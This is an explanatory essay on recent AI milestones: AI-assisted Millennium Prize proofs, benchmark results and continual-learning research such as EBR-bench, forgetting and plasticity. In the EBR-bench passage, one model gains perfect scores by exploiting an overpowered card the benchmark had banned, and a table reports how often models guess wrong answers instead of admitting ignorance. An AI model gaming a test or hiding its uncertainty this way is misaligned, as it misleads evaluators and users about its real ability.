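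Sutton would want to know the answer, since he has explained other successes by what the models had seen. But Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't solved Navier–Stokes. They had solved the version without viscosity in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's agents solved the version without a force, and their proof was significantly different. Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts might have given a model useful ideas, but couldn't have given it the final answer.

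### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a still more famous result on November 20. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a number near *x* has roughly a 1 in ln *x* chance of being prime. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to *n*. The hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on the estimate's error:

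$$\left|\pi(n) - \int_2^n \frac{dx}{\ln x}\right| \le C\sqrt{n}\,\ln n$$

Here π(*n*) is the true number of primes up to *n*, and *C* is a constant. For *n* = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498, an error of only 129. Computers had checked vast numbers of cases, but nobody could prove that the error always stays this small.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement of the proof, which he produced by working with Claude. He explains that he combined two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a comparable situation for the real problem. Near the end, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him and suggested a crucial step that he thought would astonish other mathematicians. His timeline runs from October 6 to November 16.

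He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which no person could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day after four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the one in Mathlib, and not something that merely resembled it.
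4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The fourth check matters because Lean has had bugs that let false proofs through. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false result, provided standard set theory is sound. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, though several results without one had failed.

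On November 25 a team at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version about 200 times shorter, at 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version also passed all the checks. Rubinstein is also writing an explanation that mathematicians can read, which by late November had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

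Few people expected this so soon. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the Riemann hypothesis to be settled in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement their estimate was still 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many of them don't update their forecasts often. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he quotes, argues that earlier results might have come from AI solving the famous problems that happened to suit it. That explanation doesn't work well for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had for decades named it as the result that would show AI had become dangerously capable.

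### How much was due to the mathematician and the proof checker?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI couldn't have solved the problem without months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician who also understood AI. He still called the result "truly, genuinely amazing".

Alpöge's account supports much of this objection. He chose the approach, and nobody has shown that Claude would have found it by itself. The objection is weaker against OpenAI's October manuscripts, which were usually produced without guidance after the first prompt. The Navier–Stokes work falls between the two, because OpenAI's researchers directed the agents but don't describe supplying any of the mathematics.

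Marcus also gives much of the credit to Lean and Mathlib. He has argued for years that neural networks need help from symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, and in this case a language model depended on one. Mathlib contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people spent years formalising, and without Lean, nobody could have trusted a 17-million-line proof within a day.

But checking a proof is different from finding one. OpenAI's agents had reached their solution to Navier–Stokes before GPT-6 Astra put it into Lean, so the checker mostly confirmed their work. Its role in finding the Riemann proof is harder to judge, because Alpöge published the argument only in Lean. Either way, Marcus is right that the combination worked. That counts against the view that a bare network would be enough, but it doesn't show that systems built around language models have stopped improving.

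He mainly argues that medicine, business and robotics have nothing like Lean. He says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. He compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an amazing achievement that didn't generalise to much else. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude can also write a program or draft a contract. But he may be right that getting better at proofs won't make a model much better at contracts.

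The blogger Jay Kruer, in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, explains why the checking is hard to copy elsewhere. A theorem already states exactly what counts as success, and mathematicians had been examining the wording of the Navier–Stokes problem for decades. In most work, someone has to write down the requirements first, and this can take more work than the job itself. Kruer says that about three engineers specify and test a typical computer chip for every one who designs it, though he calls this figure anecdotal. The requirements also tend to change as people discover problems. For example, a client may not know what she objects to in an invoice until she sees it.

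### Who asks the questions?

Toby Ord makes a different objection, which would apply even if AI could prove everything. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results), he argued that the deepest mathematical work lies in asking good questions and opening up new fields. Probability theory, for example, let people ask questions they previously couldn't have formulated.

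The mathematical statements that could fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that settled one every microsecond would still not reach the Erdős problem before the stars burned out, so mathematicians must have some way of going straight to the interesting questions. Ord thinks there is very little evidence on whether AI can do this, partly because nobody has a good test for it. Without a test, developers also have no obvious reward for training AI to do it.

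He tries to measure how much a question contributes. If stating a theorem takes 200 bits of information, asking whether it is true takes 199, and the answer supplies only the last bit. This neatly shows that a good question contains a lot of information, but it doesn't measure the work of finding the answer, which took 167 years for the Riemann hypothesis.

Patel argued that if AI can't ask powerful questions or invent new fields, then it solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, which suggests that they matter less than people assumed for work where someone else can set the problem. He conceded that AI had succeeded more at finding counterexamples than at building theories. The Riemann proof came a week later and was not a counterexample. A proof that long also requires finding many useful intermediate questions, a modest version of the skill Ord describes. But people had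 chosen the final target in 1859, so Ord's main point still stands.

### Outside mathematics

Other tests also show rapid progress, though their scores are harder to interpret. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic subjects. When Long Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%.

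This exaggerates the improvement somewhat. Phan's team had kept questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, so the first scores were bound to be low. Claude Fable 5.2 was also allowed to use tools. Still, the questions cover far more than mathematics, so a model can't get three-quarters of them right just by being good at proofs.

Models can also work for much longer without help. In March 2025, METR estimated that the best model had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take that person a day or more. Software is another area where models can practise against automatic checks, so these results are weaker evidence about office work than the task lengths might suggest.

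Models do less well on harder measures of quality. The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to test whether the people who maintain a software project would accept an AI's changes. Code can pass every automatic test and still be clumsy or difficult to maintain. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison the following month, at 49.1%, so a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis still fails about half of these tasks. But designers make new benchmarks difficult on purpose, and Humanity's Last Exam shows that an early score is not necessarily a permanent limit.

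Marcus's complaint about hallucinations also still applies, though much more to some models than to others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience. It then takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know:

| Model | Share of these questions on which it guessed |
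|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The firm published these figures in October and November 2026. The rates differ more than one would expect if guessing were an unavoidable result of predicting the next token. The spread fits Kalai's argument that models guess because of how developers train and test them. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that always said "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. But it does suggest that developers can reduce guessing without abandoning language models.

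### What the results can and can't refute

Together, these results are strong evidence against the idea that useful abilities were levelling off in 2024 or 2025. They also count against any claim that a system that writes one token at a time can't sustain a very long argument. They don't show that pretraining alone is enough, because the systems that produced them had also learned from rewards and could use tools and make many attempts. Someone who said in 2022 that larger models and more text wouldn't be enough could still be right.

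The results provide little evidence about whether training data are running out. Models can train on new proofs that a checker has accepted, but most other kinds of work have no similar source of new data.

They provide even less evidence about whether models can learn from their work. During the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries by sending one another text. The better version of the model that became available partway through came from a training run OpenAI had started in August, and researchers had to switch the agents over to it.

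## Do today's models learn from experience after release?

By June 2025, Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. They cleaned up transcripts, picked out clips and helped him write essays, and he rated the results about five out of ten. A new human assistant might have started no better, but would have learned what he liked. In an essay that month, Patel argued that companies find it so hard to use models as employees because models don't improve on the job as people do, even though they may be better than most people on the first day.

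Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. Suppose the teacher instead sent each pupil away after the first mistake and used what had gone wrong to write instructions for the next pupil, also a beginner. Even excellent instructions wouldn't produce a good saxophonist. Patel thought that users of language models were in the same position as this teacher, because they could keep improving the prompt but couldn't make the model practise.

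### What stands in for learning

Developers have several ways to carry information from one task to the next without changing the weights. The simplest is to keep the whole conversation in the context. The model has the exact wording of every correction, and it can pick up unstated patterns, such as the kind of invoice the worker never changes. When the context fills up, most products replace it with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Patel complained that a coding assistant would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

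A model can also keep notes, like the one about the date format. Notes work well for facts and rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model, while playing unfamiliar games, kept track of objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it invented. But to take useful notes, a model has to recognise what will matter later, and a mistaken note can mislead it for a long time.

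When there are too many notes to read, a program can search them and add only the most relevant ones to the context. This is called retrieval, and it would let the invoice assistant keep ten years of correspondence. However, the search may miss a lesson that applies more widely. If one client was angry about a bill that arrived without warning, other clients might react the same way, but a search for their names won't find the note about the first client.

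Finally, a system can revise its standing instructions after it fails. GEPA has a model study its attempts and propose changes to its prompt, then keeps the versions that score best on sample tasks. Another method, ACE, maintains a playbook and adds or drops entries as the system works. The revised instructions apply to every later task, including those where they do harm. For example, warning clients before billing them may be a good rule in general, but it would annoy a client who gets an invoice every day.

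### Telling learning from a good start

Suppose two assistants each process three batches of invoices. One scores 80 on every batch, and the other scores 50, 60 and 70. The first does better each time, but only the second improves. If the second kept gaining ten points a batch, it would overtake the first on the fifth. A benchmark that reported only their averages, 80 and 60, would not show that improvement.

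Even the second assistant's rising scores don't prove that it learned, because the later batches may have been easier. A tester can check by running it on the same batches again and wiping its memory before each one. If it still scores 50, 60 and 70, its experience made no difference.

An assistant can also learn without its scores rising, if the batches become harder. The first assistant scored 80 on every batch, but without its memory it might have scored 80, 75 and 70. Learning would then have added 0, 5 and 10 points.

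Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call this difference the *gain*. To compare different kinds of task, they divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{memory}} - \bar{r}_{\text{no memory}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{no memory}}}$$

In the last example, the first assistant averages 80 with its memory and 75 without it. If the maximum is 100, its normalised gain is 5/25, or 20%.

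### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced a test called EBR-bench in July. Models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The game is obscure, so models probably haven't trained on it much, and it requires little visual skill. Epoch uses a part of the game that has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play.

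Epoch gave the models the rulebook, a card database and a map. It told them that only the last fifth of their games would count, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Over 30 games, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement, and all stayed far below the 20 objectives an expert player achieved. They did somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher score.

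Their biggest weakness was managing fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. A day in the game ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue a round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 and gets only about 5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, so they got fewer than 8. They also tried few kinds of deck, although they could have experimented in most of their games because those games didn't count.

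Epoch later changed the test to separate learning from initial ability. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* defines a model's learning score as its result after ten games minus its result when it gets only two. Each result is the better of two scored games, so the longer run doesn't get more chances at a lucky score. In late July, the learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero.

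In an outside audit that month, Generality Labs argued that the set-up was holding the models back. The auditors found contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in the models' notes, and suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it considers organising one's own notes part of the ability it wants to measure. It did test having models keep less of the past by compacting their context at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit. With this change, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

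In September, GPT-6 Astra suddenly did much better, getting a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch banned it because it let players bypass most of the strategy.

Some recent models do better on a game-playing test after more practice. Epoch AI reported in October that, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two, while other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Opus 5.5 isn't on that list, perhaps because its large gain came in only one version of the test.

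The comparison with people is approximate. Thirteen people completed Epoch's study. Epoch couldn't wipe their memories, so it subtracted each person's result in the first two games from their result in the last two. The players knew that their first games wouldn't count, which may have exaggerated their improvement, though Epoch saw no sign that they weren't trying.

The models' weights stayed fixed during play, so the models could carry lessons forward only through notes and summaries. In July this produced no measurable learning, but within months newer models were learning a lot this way. The companies may have trained the newer models to take better notes, or the models may have become better at it as they improved generally. Epoch's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

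### Learning on six kinds of task

Asawa and colleagues tested a wider range of activities. Their six tasks involve querying a database, working on a codebase, forecasting sales, analysing disease studies, finding free radio channels and playing poker. Each contains patterns that a model has to discover as it works.

In the database task, for example, the model answers 40 questions about product reviews and scores higher when it uses fewer queries. The tables have cryptic names, and the database stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. A model that remembers this can answer later questions faster. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables and change some of the formats, so the model also has to notice that part of what it learned is out of date.

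These are some of their results:

| What the system kept | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Conversation with compaction (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Retrieved memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole conversation | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
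| Playbook (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The best system achieved about a quarter of the improvement theoretically available to it. Even an ideal learner might not reach the maximum score, so the rest can't all be counted as a failure to learn.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole conversation works better than systems designed to manage memory. With GPT-5.4, it beat notes and the playbook, but retrieval did just as well. The margins of error are several points wide, and the top two systems in the table have the same gain on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard. Keeping the whole conversation is also easier in a test with a few dozen problems than in a job that lasts for years.

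Nearly all of the best system's learning came from three of the tasks. It quickly learned to forecast sales and map the radio channels, and its memory helped it avoid complete failures with the database. It gained very little on the codebase, disease studies or poker. The researchers often saw models keep an early mistaken belief even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied old knowledge to new conditions best when it used notes, but it was then slower to learn what had changed.

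All the models in this study came out before those that began to improve at Earthborne Rangers, so newer ones may do better.

### Twelve hours on one problem

*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, tests whether models improve during a single long job. It contains 134 tasks, including scientific data analysis, software engineering and financial work, and gives a model at least 12 hours for each. The model can test its work freely and submit it to a hidden judge for feedback. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, together spent about 38,000 hours on the tasks.

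Progress on any one task was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. Average progress over all the tasks closely followed a curve that levels off towards a ceiling. Khatri's team fitted the same kind of curve to reinforcement learning, but measured against computation rather than hours of work. ByteDance also found that leading models' learning speed had roughly doubled every three months since September 2025.

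The curve tracks the best score so far, which would rise even if a model guessed at random, so the curve alone doesn't prove that models learn from experience. ByteDance therefore compared continuous runs with repeated fresh starts. The continuous runs did better, which is good evidence that the models used what had happened earlier.

This kind of learning answers only part of Patel's complaint. A model may spend 12 hours learning to speed up one program, but *EdgeBench* doesn't test whether the model would then need less time for the next one.

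### Eight methods, no overall winner

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared text-based methods with methods that change the weights. It tested eight methods, nearly always on Qwen3-8B, a small model with about 8 billion weights. Two, GEPA and ACE, revised the text given to the model. Four trained its weights, and the other two compressed information into a small added component or a temporary change to the weights.

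In one experiment, a model had to learn to use software tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. GEPA, which revises a prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when it moved on to biology. Forgetting can therefore happen even when the weights stay the same. GEPA used a single prompt throughout, so changes that helped with biology could damage what it had written for finance. Separate prompts might have prevented this, provided the system knew which one to use. Only SDFT, which trains a model while keeping it close to its earlier version, finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

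SDFT did badly when the researchers used it to train a model on facts that had recently changed on Wikipedia. The model's score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. With GEPA, the model learned the most new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones also fell, from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, handled the changes better than the other methods that update the model's weights. However, the model trained with it got worse at predicting from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise, a task in which luck often determines the reward.

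The researchers also tested Gmail jobs in which each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step jobs from 32.4% to 46.5%, but all the systems they tried rarely succeeded on ten-step jobs.

The researchers conclude that revising prompts is not enough in most of these situations. That may be true of Qwen3-8B, which they ran without extended reasoning, but a small model may be bad at writing and following useful instructions. The progress on EBR-bench suggests that stronger models can get much more out of text. The comparison is better evidence that no single method suits every kind of change.

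### Can notes convey a skill?

Defenders of today's models can reply to Patel that a system can learn without changing its weights, and results from EBR-bench now support this. When the same model does better after ten games than after two, it has learned something from those games, even though its weights are the same. Patel's claim that models don't improve with practice fairly described the models in Epoch's first tests, but it is no longer true of the best ones, at least in this game.

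Patel's saxophone example is about a skill that is harder to write down. Epoch AI tested a version of this by giving models all the advice an experienced player could think of. The models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though Epoch AI later found that a guide with more specific, step-by-step instructions helped more. Someone had to master the game before they could write such a guide, and it works because each game starts from the same situation, while much office work varies more.

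But Patel's example also depends on every new pupil being a beginner. A professional saxophonist could do a lot with a page of notes about an unfamiliar piece. Language models are already skilled at many tasks, so information may often be what they lack in a particular job. An assistant that writes good reminders may only need to know that one client hates phone calls. A note won't help much if the assistant lacks a skill the job requires, such as telling an angry email from a brisk one.

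The tests so far are also much shorter than most jobs. Epoch tried giving models 18 games of Earthborne Rangers instead of 10, but the extra practice had little effect, and Epoch dropped the longer runs in September. People can keep improving at the game over dozens of plays.

Epoch has also tried models on its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models attempted 11 tasks, with about as much background information as a new employee would have. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, but none could reliably meet Epoch's standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that those newer models didn't meet the standard for an employee either. In the first study, each model had one attempt at each task and no human help, whereas a manager would normally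 return a new employee's first report with comments and expect the next one to be better.

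## Can a network keep learning without losing what it knows?

A manager who returns a report with comments expects the employee to remember them next year and still know how to do the rest of the job. Developers who try to make a model learn this way by changing its weights run into two problems. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys old abilities. The other is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time gradually loses the ability to learn. A network can have either problem without the other, and some fixes for one make the other worse.

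### How new learning damages old learning

Forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many purposes. Suppose the invoice assistant predicts how many weeks late a client will pay by adding two weights, one that applies if the client is abroad and one if the invoice is large. It first trains on large invoices to foreign clients, who pay two weeks late. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and stops when each reaches 1.

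Next it trains on small invoices to foreign clients, who pay three weeks late. The weight for large invoices has no effect here, so gradient descent changes only the other weight, from 1 to 3. The assistant's predictions for the small invoices are now correct, but its prediction for the large ones has risen from two weeks late to four.

Weights of 3 and −1 would have fitted both kinds of invoice. The network lost what it had learned from the first kind only because nothing in the new data reflected it. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found much the same thing when they trained a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2, and it quickly stopped getting the first set of sums right.

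Chen and colleagues sort the traditional remedies for forgetting into three families. The first mixes old examples into the new training data, which works well but requires storing those examples, which privacy rules sometimes forbid. The second penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The third freezes the old weights and adds new ones for each task. Freezing protects old knowledge best, but the new weights may benefit less from what the network already knows.

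### How a network stops learning

Many networks are built from units that add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Training can push a unit's weights so far that the total is negative for every input it receives, so the unit always outputs zero. Gradient descent adjusts a weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. Small changes to this unit's weights have no effect, so gradient descent stops adjusting them and the unit keeps outputting zero.

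*Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) lists these dead units as one cause of lost plasticity and steadily growing weights as another, since networks with large weights often train more slowly. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues report that a network loses most of the directions in which its error has meaningful curvature before it fails to learn a new task. This leaves gradient descent with few useful directions to follow.

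Human brains keep much more of their plasticity. Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

Forgetting and loss of plasticity need different tests, because a model that had stopped learning entirely might get a perfect score for not forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures forgetting by training a model on several tasks in a row. For every task except the last, it subtracts the model's score just after learning that task from its score at the end of all the training, then averages the differences. If a model learns three tasks and its scores on the first two fall from 80 to 50 and from 70 to 60, the result is −20. To measure plasticity, a tester can compare how well the old network and a fresh one learn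 the same new task.

### Two thousand pairs of pictures

The best-known demonstration of lost plasticity is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, a 2024 Nature paper by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues in Sutton's group at Alberta. The researchers trained a network on a long sequence of small tasks using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images, and the researchers then tested it on 200 new ones. For each new pair, the network kept its weights except those leading to the final answer, which the researchers reset.

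The tasks didn't get harder on average, so a network that could still learn as well as it did at the start should have done about as well on the last task as on the first. Networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only very simple patterns. The 2023 preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* reports a fall from 89% to 77%. Guessing would score 50%, so the network lost about a third of its advantage over chance.

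The researchers found the same problem in a larger image network with 18 layers. They trained it on five classes of picture, then ten, and so on up to a hundred, and compared it each time with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training improved accuracy at first but began to reduce it after 40 classes, and by the end the old network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

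Agents that learn from reward can do worse still. The researchers trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that companies have also used to train language models. The agent improved for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing every episode, although neither its body nor the floor had changed. Its behaviour had kept changing the data it learned from, and most of its network's units had become dormant. The kind of agent Sutton wants would therefore have this problem too, unless it used a different learning algorithm.

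### Continual backpropagation

Networks start with small random weights, which give their units a variety of behaviours for training to build on. Dohare and colleagues think that long training uses up this variety. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, keeps adding more. After each ordinary training update, it does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It updates a usefulness score for each unit.
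2. It sets aside units that are too new to judge, for instance those that have been through fewer than 1,000 updates.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of the remaining units to a running count of replacements due.
4. When the count passes one, it picks the mature unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

The score for unit *i* is

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

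where *hᵢ* is the unit's output and the *w<sub>ik</sub>* are its outgoing weights. A unit that is nearly always silent gets a low score, and so does a busy one that the next layer ignores. Setting the outgoing weights to zero means that the new unit can't disturb the network until training finds a use for it. It also gives the unit a score of zero, which is why the algorithm must protect new units for a while.

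Replacement is slow. The last hidden layer of the 18-layer network had 512 units, and the replacement fraction was one in 100,000 per update, so about one unit was replaced every 200 updates.

This alone kept the image networks learning, and in the hundred-class test it completely removed the loss of plasticity. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the walking robot improving. The penalty is an old and simple technique, and by itself it kept the network improving on the picture pairs for at least 5,000 tasks. Several other popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser, made the loss of plasticity worse.

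*Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2025) compared resetting whole units with resetting only the least useful individual weights. Resetting weights worked better in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation, which keeps the size of a layer's signals steady. Transformers use a form of layer normalisation, so the published version of continual backpropagation may not be the best one for a language model. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia's 2026 thesis extends the work to other architectures.

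### "Totally curable"

In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. The cure he described gives each weight its own learned step size, as in IDBD, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. The network also keeps generating new units and testing whether they are useful, as in continual backpropagation.

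The Nature study supports only the second part, and it examines a problem other than forgetting. It didn't test whether the networks remembered earlier picture pairs, and in the hundred-class experiment it kept training them on the old classes so that forgetting wouldn't affect the results.

Continual backpropagation could even cause some forgetting. It scores each unit's usefulness with a running average, in which an update from 500 steps ago counts for less than 1% as much as the latest one. If the invoice assistant uses a unit only for end-of-year accounts, the unit's score might fall so low by June that the algorithm could replace it.

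Learned step sizes are a reasonable proposal for curing forgetting because they might prevent ordinary training from overwriting such units, but the evidence so far comes from small problems. The cure for lost plasticity has so far worked in modest networks. The 18-layer network has around 11 million weights, while large language models have hundreds of billions or more. Dohare and colleagues wrote that a systematic study at that scale was impossible because a single training run would cost millions of dollars. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that Oak Lab hopes to combine the two parts well "in the next couple years".

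### Learning from one's own answers

Researchers who start from existing language models have instead addressed forgetting by changing the data the model learns from. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples. When models trained by the two methods did equally well on a new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities.

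Their explanation is about how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. They measured this distance on the new task with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D = \sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 60%. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in the same proportions, so the model uses A 75% of the time and B 25%. The divergence is ln 2.5, or about 0.9.

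Now suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on examples by an expert who always uses B. The model ends up just as accurate, but the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the expert always used a method that the model had chosen only once in a thousand attempts, the divergence would be about 6.9.

Reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model because it trains the model on answers it already tends to give. Pari and colleagues found that the model forgot more the further it diverged from the original. In a small test problem, they built a set of fixed examples that solved the new task with the least possible divergence, and training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The reward itself may therefore have little to do with preventing forgetting, and a developer might get the same protection from well-chosen examples.

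The drawback is that a model can't be rewarded for an answer it never gives, which also limits RLVR on very hard problems. The assistant could hardly learn a client's new address this way.

### Using the model as its own teacher

On-policy distillation is meant to combine the advantages of both methods. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer, and a teacher model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each step. The student learns from its own output, as in reinforcement learning, but gets feedback on every token instead of a single score at the end.

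The teacher normally has to be a stronger model. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) avoids this by using the same model in both roles. Only the teacher copy has a worked example in its context, so training transfers the benefit of the example into the student's weights. This method, SDFT, needs no reward. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a similar method, SDPO, in which the teacher is given feedback, such as an error message, instead of the right answer. Patel's idea of training a model to act as if it still had a finished work session in its context follows the same pattern.

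According to the same paper, the developers of such methods claim that models can learn new tasks almost seamlessly, without the usual forgetting. The independent evidence is mixed. SDFT did best when a small Qwen model learned three subjects in turn, but did badly when the facts changed. That test used an altered version of SDFT, in which the teacher was the model from the previous stage. In the original, the teacher is the current model with an example to read, so the test is weak evidence against the original method.

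Distillation can also restore abilities that later training has weakened. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes training an internal assistant at the AI company Thinking Machines. Training Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and ordinary chat raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Lu then used the original model as a teacher on ordinary requests. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%.

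But Lu also found that training a model on a fixed set of its own past answers made it worse. Each batch differs slightly, by chance, from the model's usual behaviour, so each update changes the model a little, and the saved answers no longer match what it would write. Any protection from training on a model's own answers seems to require newly generated ones.

### Fast notes and slow weights

Another way to protect the weights is to ask less of them. A model that has to store every lesson in its weights will put a passing detail about one task in the same place as a general skill. In May 2026, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, divided the work between weights and prompts. Their method has two loops:

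- In the fast loop, GEPA revises a set of four or eight prompts. It can use the full text of the model's attempts, including any error messages.
- In the slow loop, reinforcement learning makes six updates to the weights while the model practises with those prompts. Then the fast loop runs again.

The researchers compared this with reinforcement learning alone on three tasks, mostly using Qwen3-8B. In CodeIO, the model predicts what a program will output, and in HoVer-hard, it checks claims against several documents. The ceilings in the table are estimates, from fitted curves, of the accuracy each method would eventually reach.

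| Task | Ceiling, reinforcement learning alone | Ceiling, fast and slow | Reduction in steps to match reinforcement learning's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 43.0% | 47.4% | 3.0 times fewer |
| Maths | 46.4% | 49.2% | 1.4 times fewer |
| HoVer-hard | 17.3% | 25.0% | 3.0 times fewer |

Counting steps leaves out the computation used to revise the prompts. At the same accuracy, the combined method kept the model closer to its original behaviour, with up to 70% less KL divergence.

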